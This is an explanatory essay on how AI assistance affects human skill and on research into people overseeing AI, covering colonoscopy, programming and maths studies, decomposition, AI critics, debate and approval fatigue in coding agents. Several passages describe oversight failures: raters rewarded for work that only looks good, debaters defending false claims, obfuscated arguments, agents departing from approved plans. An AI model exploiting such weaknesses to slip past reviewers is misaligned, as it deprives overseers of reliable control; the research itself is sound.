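The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants that run under automatic control. Designers automate what they can and leave a human operator to watch the system and take over when something goes wrong, so the operator rarely runs the plant by hand. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner keeps overshooting and correcting, so the output swings around the target. After enough time spent watching, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

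He may not even be able to tell what is going wrong. If a temperature swings after he adjusts a valve, the cause could be the original fault or his own clumsy adjustment.

Like manual skill, knowledge fades without use. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. An office could rely on its experienced staff in the same way. Suppose ten officials have all compared bids by hand when their town adopts an assistant. If one of them retires each year and each replacement has only ever worked with the assistant, then after five years half the office has never compared bids unaided, even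 though the contracts may have been as good as ever throughout.

A better assistant gives people less practice at taking over. Suppose it handles 500 comparisons a year and an official has to take over 2 percent of them, so she practices on ten cases. If she has to take over only 0.2 percent with the next model, she gets one case a year, and it is probably harder than the ten were. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

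Some lost skills don't matter. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when there were complications. He says that 15 or 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This is a good reply to Bainbridge where the technology improves enough to handle its own failures, but a weaker one where people need the skill to judge the technology. The bus official may never have to add up prices by hand again, but she still has to know enough about bus contracts to suspect a price that leaves out the fuel.

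### How a crew replaces itself

Seifert and Hutchins argue that a working group has to train new members while it does its job. On the ships they studied, sailors learned partly from mistakes. An error shows what a novice doesn't yet know, so a more experienced sailor can explain exactly that, and anyone within earshot can learn from it too. Novices also learn by catching other people's errors. But a busy plotter may have time only to complain about an error without explaining it, which teaches very little.

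If an assistant takes over the beginners' jobs, the group still produces its result, but the beginners no longer make the mistakes they would learn from. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practicing and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes good. Never-skilling can leave an office without expertise even though no individual has lost any ability. Detecting deskilling requires comparing how well people do now with how well they used to do, while detecting never-skilling requires comparing it with how well they would have learned without the assistant.

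### Do doctors get worse at finding growths?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that began using an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the screen, and the centers used it only on some days. In the three months before it was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, on days without the AI, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648. If lost skill explained the whole difference, about 60 of every 1,000 patients examined without the AI had adenomas that the doctors missed but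 would previously have found.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it. These doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they can hardly have forgotten within months what an adenoma looks like.

But the AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many procedures in the second period. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. Even with the AI running, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, a smaller share than before they had it. The AI may have made up for only part of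 their decline, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the difference may be chance. The average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

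| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Once the researchers accounted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well after they stopped using the AI as they had before it.

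These results do not rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 percent. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first phase and the last, so one would expect them to improve. Without a comparison group that never used AI, we can't tell whether they would have improved more on their own.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the Polish decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. (Yuichi Mori, a physician and researcher, worked on both studies.) This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit a third study. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one center for three years. Half of the rooms had AI, and the doctors worked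 both with and without it. In 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at it kept a higher rate.

This study has its own weaknesses. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result, notes that the team included developers of the AI system and that no beginners took part. The doctors also found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues explain that these were mostly large growths, which AI would hardly help anyone see, so the two groups of patients probably differed in ways that the matching missed. They add that studies of deskilling have varied too much to allow definite conclusions. Together, the colonoscopy studies give some reason to worry about doctors' attention when the AI is off, but little evidence that doctors lose their ability.

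### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a new skill when they work with AI. They asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once, to complete two short tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

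*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the programmers who had used AI scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more. Seifert and Hutchins saw much the same thing on the ships. The people with AI were not significantly faster on average, but they all finished the second task in time, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

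Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. Participants with AI scored lower than those without it at every level of experience, so the result isn't limited to beginners.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of what people did with the AI and sorted them into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
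|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find or check for errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

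The people who asked only about concepts learned about as much as people without AI, and took a few minutes longer than those who handed everything to the AI. But these groups are tiny, and the 86 percent comes from two people. Participants also chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn to begin with.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people had learned within the hour, not what they would know after a month of using Trio at work. The researchers had also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, so, as in many jobs, people had little reason to stop and learn.

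### Students with a chatbot

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a larger trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practiced mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, another with a tutor that was built on the same model but used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only traditional resources such as textbooks. The trial covered about 15 percent of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

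In practice sessions, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than students without AI, and those with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had it. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that students who had used the tutor did not score significantly differently from those who had practiced without AI.

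These percentages are relative. If students without AI had averaged 30 points out of 100 in both practice and the exam, the chatbot group would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 on the exam. The tutor group would have averaged about 68 in practice. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that the chatbot was helping. It would also have overrated the tutor, which more than doubled practice scores but did not change exam scores.

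The tutor probably did better because students had to work on the problems themselves. But PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students copied the ordinary chatbot's flawed answers onto their practice sheets, so some of the damage may have come from practicing wrong methods, which the teachers' input would have helped to prevent.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ruled out that explanation by giving the AI the right answers. In their first experiment, American adults recruited online worked on 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while people who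 had worked alone solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

Part of this gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could meet that minimum without knowing any mathematics, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. A second experiment, with 585 people, tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with the AI group at 71 percent and the other group at 77, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

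Even the smaller gap may be an overestimate. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on one online platform, about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and a quarter still did after stricter warnings. For the final study, they switched platforms and checked screen recordings. If some of Liu and colleagues' unaided participants secretly used a chatbot, they would still have had it for the last three problems, when the AI group had just lost theirs.

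In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for people who had asked for hints. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent for people who never had access to it. Both of these groups had worked alone, so the difference between them must come mostly from the kind of person who ignores an AI that offers answers. The people who asked only for hints may have differed from the rest in the same way, so their higher score may not be due to asking for hints. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons do not establish causes.

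The experiment probably shows the effect of missed practice, along with a reluctance to start making an effort after being given answers. Fifteen minutes is too short for people to forget how to multiply fractions. Participants' pay didn't depend on being right, so they lost no money by not trying.

### Workers who kept what they had learned

A study of 5,172 customer support agents suggests the opposite. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a company that introduced an AI to suggest replies during live conversations with customers. Tsipursky reports that agents with the AI resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, and that newer and less skilled agents gained the most. During outages of the AI, agents who had been using it kept some of their improvement. The less experienced ones also seemed to have adopted ways of communicating that stronger colleagues used.

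This is an effect of the tool as well as an effect with it, because some of it stayed with the person. The outages are weaker evidence than a planned experiment, and they happened in one company doing one kind of work. But unlike the fraction experiments, the study observed people at their real jobs, where they had reasons to do well.

A smaller hint of the same thing comes from medicine. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI went on to do better on measures of quality. With so few doctors, individual differences could easily explain the result.

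In other cases people gain a lot while they have the AI but keep nothing afterwards. Shen and Tamkin mention experiments by Wu and colleagues, in which AI improved people's writing but not their performance on later tasks they did alone. They also mention a study by Wiles and colleagues, who likened AI to an exoskeleton because it gave consultants without a technical background new abilities in data science, which they lost when they no longer had the AI.

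### Why the results differ

Tsipursky suggests that the effect on competence depends on what people have to do with the AI's advice. A support agent reads a suggested reply, perhaps changes it, sends it, and finds out within a minute whether the customer calms down. Then another customer calls with a similar problem. But a student who copies a solution skips working it out, which was the purpose of the exercise.

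This fits most of the evidence. The Turkish tutor made students do the work and did no harm, and the programmers who only asked about concepts had to write the code themselves. It also fits colonoscopy, where the doctor still steers the camera and studies the screen while the AI marks growths. But Tsipursky calls it a hypothesis, and only the Turkish trial randomly assigned people to different kinds of help. Those two kinds probably differed in accuracy as well as in whether they gave answers.

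The hypothesis doesn't explain why the support agents learned more with AI but the students didn't. Students with the tutor worked on the problems and got far more of them right in practice, yet they learned no more than students with textbooks. The agents may have learned more because the AI showed them something they had no other way of seeing. Most companies don't write down how an excellent colleague handles an angry customer, whereas the method for a mathematics problem is in the textbook. If this explanation is right, people learn most from an assistant when it shows them good methods they would otherwise have missed and they then have to use them.

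The bus official's work has some features of each case. The assistant may show her a new way to compare penalty clauses, which she has to adapt to her own town. But she rarely compares bids, and the feedback comes late, so she will probably learn more from using the assistant on the monthly fines, where the bus company will complain about any mistake in the town's favor.

### Can people tell?

A doctor whose detection rate fell by as much as the average in the Polish study would have trouble noticing. The doctors in that study each did about 40 colonoscopies without AI in each three-month period. At 28.4 percent, a doctor would expect to find adenomas in about 11 of 40 patients, and at 22.4 percent in about nine. Luck alone can easily change the count by more than two, so a doctor who had become worse would still have roughly a 31 percent chance of finding adenomas in at least as many patients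 in the second period as in the first. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall by the usual statistical standard, a doctor would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period. At the same pace, that would take around five years before the change and another five after it.

How readily people notice a decline in their own ability depends a great deal on whether they find out about their mistakes. A programmer whose code crashes knows at once that something is wrong. But a doctor who misses an adenoma sends the patient home with a clean result, and may never hear of it if a cancer appears years later.

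An assistant can remove that signal. Bainbridge noted that automatic control can camouflage a fault in a plant by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to control. An assistant similarly compensates for its user's weaknesses, so her work looks equally good whether or not she could still do it without help. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on automated software, though not AI, for more than a decade. Losing the software revealed that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

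Lenharo cites a survey of American health workers in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses were worried about losing their skills. But worry is a poor measure of loss, because a physician who worries may have lost nothing, and the accountants might not have worried at all.

The experiments that asked people about their own learning have mixed results. PsyPost reports a significant mismatch between how much the Turkish students thought they had learned and how well they did. The programmers who had used AI were more realistic, and said they had learned less than the other group did. However, they answered after taking the quiz, so they may have been judging by how it went. They also found the quiz about as difficult as the other group did, even though they scored 17 points lower. Shaw and Nave's participants were more confident when they had a chatbot, even though it was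 often wrong.

People can become overconfident by losing skill without noticing. If the official could once judge 90 percent of cases correctly on her own and can now judge 75 percent, she will overestimate herself by 15 points just by keeping her old, accurate opinion of herself. This matters when she disagrees with an assistant that is right 85 percent of the time. She was right to back herself when she was at 90 percent, but at 75 percent she is right in only 35 percent of their disagreements, if their errors are independent. If she still backed herself, she would be following a sensible rule, to trust whoever is more accurate, with an outdated estimate of her own accuracy.

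Surveys of people at work cannot supply the right number. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, knowledge workers reported less cognitive effort and less confidence when they used generative AI, according to Shen and Tamkin. This need not contradict Shaw and Nave, since people could easily trust an answer more because an AI gave it and trust themselves less for having needed the AI.

Reports of less effort are also hard to interpret. The official would correctly give the same survey answer, that the assistant saves her effort, whether it saved her from copying figures into a table, which takes away nothing she needs, or from thinking about what the town wants from a bus company. As Shen and Tamkin point out, surveys like this may not show what AI causes, since people who dislike effort may use AI more in the first place. To find out whether the official's ability has changed, somebody would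 have to give her a set of bids without the assistant and compare the result with what she did before.

### Whose idea was it?

People can also be wrong about which part of the work was theirs. Liu and colleagues compared people's accounts of their AI use with their conversation logs. Of the 37 who said they had not used the AI, six had sent it at least one message within about the previous 15 minutes. They may have reasonably decided that a trivial message didn't count. Still, this was an easy question about a very recent event. Remembering which arguments in a report the AI suggested is much harder a month after writing it.

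People often remember a fact long after they have forgotten where they learned it. When they write with an assistant, the finished text gives them few clues about which ideas were theirs, because a paragraph may contain the official's point in the assistant's words, or the assistant's point after she has rewritten it twice. Once she has agreed with both kinds of point and defended them to her manager, they all feel like her own, and in a sense they are.

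Such a mistake makes it harder for her to judge her own ability, since she will count some of the assistant's good ideas as evidence of what she can do. It can also make her less able to check the assistant's advice. Suppose the assistant recommends the same company next year, and she is reassured because this matches her own impression that the company is reliable. If her impression comes from the draft the assistant wrote last year, the match is not independent evidence for the recommendation.

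## Can AI help people oversee AI that outperforms them?

The official could get a second opinion that doesn't depend on her memory of last year's draft, most quickly from another AI. AI safety researchers have the same idea for a larger problem. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of the models' output. As the output gets longer and harder to judge, raters may reward work that only looks good, and the training then reinforces whatever fooled them. Researchers in scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, look for ways to use AI to help people judge work they could not have done themselves.

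People can still contribute to overseeing AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on nearly 4,000 questions of the kind an overseer might face, such as whether an AI agent's plan is safe. Groups of three people were right on 62.5 percent of the questions and the model Claude Sonnet on 65.3 percent, but the groups and the model made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78 percent.

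### Splitting a question into parts

Suppose an assistant has estimated what each bus company will cost over five years, and the calculation is too long for the official to check. An AI can help her check an estimate by splitting the task into smaller questions, such as what the company charges per route, whether any annex adds to that, and how many routes the town will need in the third year. She can easily answer each one from a page or two, and the AI combines her answers into a verdict. But she has to trust that the questions cover everything relevant and that the AI combined her answers correctly. If none of the questions covers the annexes, she can answer them all correctly and still approve a wrong estimate.

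Small errors also add up. If the verdict depends on nine answers, and she gets each right 95 percent of the time with independent errors, she will get all nine right only 63 percent of the time (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63).

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this method on 191 questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about. The model split each question into about nine parts, answered them, passed about a fifth of them to people because its confidence was low, and then put together a final answer. Accuracy was higher than that of people working alone, by 10 points on factual questions that required a web search and by 25 points on questions about long texts. But on the long texts, the model passed on only 0.5 percent of the parts, so people are unlikely to have produced much of that gain.

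On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points, and on three sets of questions about deception it did not change. The deception questions show how splitting can lose sight of what matters. People were supposed to find out whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The model divided up the content of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts asked about the AI's behavior. (Each set had only about two dozen questions on average, so the exact figures are shaky.)

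Shi and colleagues had the model explain how each part related to the whole question. It also filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit. On a large set of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96 percent of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Across all the questions, their accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5 to 64.5 percent. But on the questions the model got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. With another kind of help, a list of three possible answers in random order, it fell similarly, from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause, but people did better without help when the model was wrong, which is when an overseer is most useful.

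### Having an AI criticize the work

The official could instead ask a second AI to find faults in the draft. If this AI points to the fuel surcharge in the annex, she can look it up and decide whether the criticism is justified. But she still has to trust the parts of the draft that the second AI doesn't criticize.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured how much critics miss by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

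These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a draft that a critic passes is still bad. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and that the critic catches 71 percent of these and never flags a good draft. It passes 58 bad drafts and 800 good ones, so 6.8 percent of the drafts it passes are bad. If critics together catch 93 percent, the figure falls to 1.7 percent. But if all 200 errors are of a kind that no critic catches, it stays at 20 percent, the same as before the review.

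Real critics also complain about things that aren't wrong. Litvak did not measure how often this happens, and a system that objected to every sentence would have found all the inserted mistakes. When the AI conference AAAI-26 tried AI reviews, people who gave feedback valued them for catching technical errors that human reviewers overlooked. But *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) also reports complaints that the reviews nitpicked and misread papers.

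*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts notice when an AI that rates teaching videos is wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors the researchers planted in the AI's ratings, and wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught more errors when the AI reported something that wasn't there (51 percent) than when it missed something that was (40 percent). After seeing a planted error, experts revised 21 percent of their own ratings, and the error misdirected 17 percent of those revisions, so relatively few of the planted errors made an expert's own rating worse.

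How much an AI critic misleads people depends on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's model Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7 percent of all the sentences correctly, but only about 60 percent of the 280 for which its confidence was lowest. People working alone judged 69.3 percent of those 280 correctly, compared with 73.3 percent when they saw the AI's search results and quotations but not its verdict. This evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

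When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86 percent where the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. Jain and colleagues got their best result, 91.3 percent on all the sentences, by using the AI's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of people who saw the evidence where it wasn't. So people can improve on an AI that is better than they are overall. But in a later round, people had become better at the task, and the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate overall.

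An AI critic probably helps most when the person knows exactly what to look for. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for checking court cases in which one side never responds. The reviewer has to confirm that each case meets a list of legal requirements. People with the assistant were more accurate than either unaided people or the assistant alone. They sometimes relied on it too much but caught most of its mistakes.

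### Letting two AIs argue

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to oversee AI in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. A long analysis may contain hundreds of steps, too many for the judge to check, but each debater has a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge has to check only that step. Irving and colleagues supposed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

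In the bus example, one AI might argue for the second-cheapest company and another for the third. If the first says that its company costs $1.2 million, the second can cite the annex, and the official can check it. She hears both cases and decides which is stronger. She has to trust that an opponent would have found any decisive flaw, and that she won't just choose the better speaker. If both debaters overlook the annex, they may argue well about other things, such as punctuality, without alerting her to it.

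Early experiments gave mixed results. One in 2022 found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text they could not read in full. A later one found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest human experiment, which asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology. Some participants watched two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Others instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true statement or the false one.

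| How people judged | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups, with confident votes counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the last two rows show a statistically significant change. Debate helped, but 42 percent of the people who read a debate still chose the false statement afterwards, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They had also started ten points below the people with a single adviser, which left them more room to improve. People who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate were right 74 percent of the time, so their confidence was a useful signal. Discussing the debate in a group didn't improve people's answers further, so the gain from voting seems to come from combining separate judgments.

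Two other experiments suggest more modest benefits. Jain and colleagues showed people one AI argument for each verdict on a sentence, which worked no better than giving them no help. *Confirmation bias* reports a study in which 192 people talked with a model that was right on three quarters of the questions. People who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others. Both groups would have done slightly better by always accepting the model's answer, though the arguments did help when the model was wrong. In a second study, people who checked a model's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

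Human judges are slow and expensive, so companies might prefer to let a weaker AI judge the debates. Carro and colleagues found that this is unreliable. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. When three copies of one model discussed their verdicts, a copy that disagreed with the other two was more likely to give up its answer when it was right (25.8 percent of the time) than when it was wrong (17.7 percent). On panels of different models, the lone dissenter was more likely to give up its answer when it was wrong.

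### Who judges the assistant?

All of these methods use an AI to help judge an AI. If the official can't tell whether a recommendation is sound, she may not be able to tell whether a criticism of it is sound either, and a third AI that judged the critic would raise the same problem. If she trusts the last AI only because it is the last, no person has judged the recommendation. *Confirmation bias* describes this problem as a potential "dependency trap", because people want AI to help where expert human judgment is unreliable or hard to get, but they need human judgment to know whether the AI is reliable there. A track record can't show that the AI is reliable if the work is beyond everyone, because nobody can score it.

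The usual reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A school bus that picks up children at ten stops can visit the stops in 3,628,800 orders, and finding a good one is hard. But if an AI proposes a route, an official can check that no child rides for more than 40 minutes by adding up ten driving times. As long as those times are right, she doesn't need to know how the AI found the route or whether it was trying to mislead her. Computer-checked proofs are an extreme case of this.

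But if the AI says that this is the shortest route, adding up the driving times is not enough to check the claim, because one of the other 3,628,799 routes might be shorter. Similarly, a person can confirm that a bid contains a surcharge by looking at one annex, but has to read the whole bid to confirm that it contains none. Checking is easy when the answer comes with something short that proves it and the person can say exactly what would count as a good answer. It is much harder when the claim is that nothing is missing, which may be why the errors that all of Litvak's critics overlooked were omissions.

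Critics and debaters are useful because they can sometimes turn a hard check into an easy one. If another AI finds a shorter route and shows it to the official, she can verify it herself by adding up the driving times. If it finds nothing, she is relying on how well it searched. She can test that by giving it routes she knows she can shorten, though the results are weaker evidence of how well it searches much harder ones.

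Even an honest and capable critic may fail if the argument is too complicated. Carro and colleagues mention theoretical work on such "obfuscated arguments", in which a debater may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show where the mistake is, leaving the judge no single step to check. Shi and colleagues suggest that overseeing AI far more capable than people may require the AI to supply evidence, tests or subtasks that people can verify. People could then keep judging a good deal of work beyond their ability, but only where such evidence exists.

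### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent can take actions as well as write, so a person may have to judge each step before it happens. Suppose the official has an agent update the town's bus routes. It opens the route database, changes stops, and writes to parents, asking her permission as it goes. After sixty requests, she may no longer be reading them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

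Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. This alone doesn't show carelessness, since nearly all the requests may be harmless, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

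The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. The drop during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little to lose at the beginning. However, the testers who approved requests fastest may also have been the most likely to reach 50.

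People look much harder at plans than at single commands. When Claude Code proposes a plan, users reject it 39 percent of the time. A plan concerns what they want done, which they know better than the agent does, whereas a single command may mean little without the steps around it. But approving a plan doesn't guarantee the agent will follow it. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Oregon State University's announcement of a talk on agents in scientific work, uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what people ask for and how the agent pursues it.

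As people gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to require approval less often and interrupt more. According to a summary of Anthropic's study *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupt it in 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt when something looks unusual. That could be a better use of their attention, as long as serious mistakes look unusual.

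Grunde-McLaughlin et al. (2026) found that people who checked the record of an AI agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new way of displaying the record helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

People could also approve in advance what an agent may do. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users tend to grant too many permissions, although they become less willing to grant them after the agent makes a mistake. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant permission requests was usually an automated AI check, which users could not always control.

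### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of agents causes much of this trouble. Users have to pursue their own goals while checking that the agent is acting safely. To judge a single request properly, they must know what the agent has done, what it plans to do and what could go wrong. The agent produces information faster than anyone can read it, so users take shortcuts. The paper cites research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

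They go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because someone who mostly approves an agent's work loses the attention and skill needed to judge it. This is Bainbridge's irony applied to agents. The tester experiment supports the claim about attention, though attention may recover after a break. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker, as the colonoscopy studies showed.

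Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success, training may favor whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. This would make careful review harder, and people would approve even more. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that this has happened with agents, but ratings have the same weakness, which motivated research on scalable oversight.

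The paper proposes many remedies. The agent could ask for approval only when an action has serious consequences, and present related actions together. People could record their own view before seeing the agent's, take breaks, and regularly do the work without AI. Organizations could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and could choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

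They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorize while it is still working. That difference is real, but experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, which suggests that people do adapt to some extent. They answer the objection that better explanations will solve the problem by pointing out that reading explanations also takes attention and that an explanation can be wrong.

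Some remedies would be easy to try on the bus routes. The agent could show the official one list of the stops it would move, along with the longest ride any child would have before and after the changes, instead of asking her for permission sixty times. She could check a few of the times herself and then decide whether the letters should go out.

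## Which working arrangements keep judgment with the person?

The official would read the agent's list of bus stops differently if she had first noted which stops she would move herself. An office can decide when its staff see an AI's answer, what they must do before accepting it, and who they are accountable to afterwards. Researchers have tested some of these arrangements in experiments, but others are supported by little more than a good argument.

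### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who see a recommendation before forming their own view are more likely to agree with it, an effect called anchoring. Deciding first avoids this and leaves a record of what the person thought before the AI could influence them.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 American adults recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, people had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then change their answer, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it. These three designs are called cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick acceptance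 and push people to think. Their results did not differ significantly, so the table combines them. It shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

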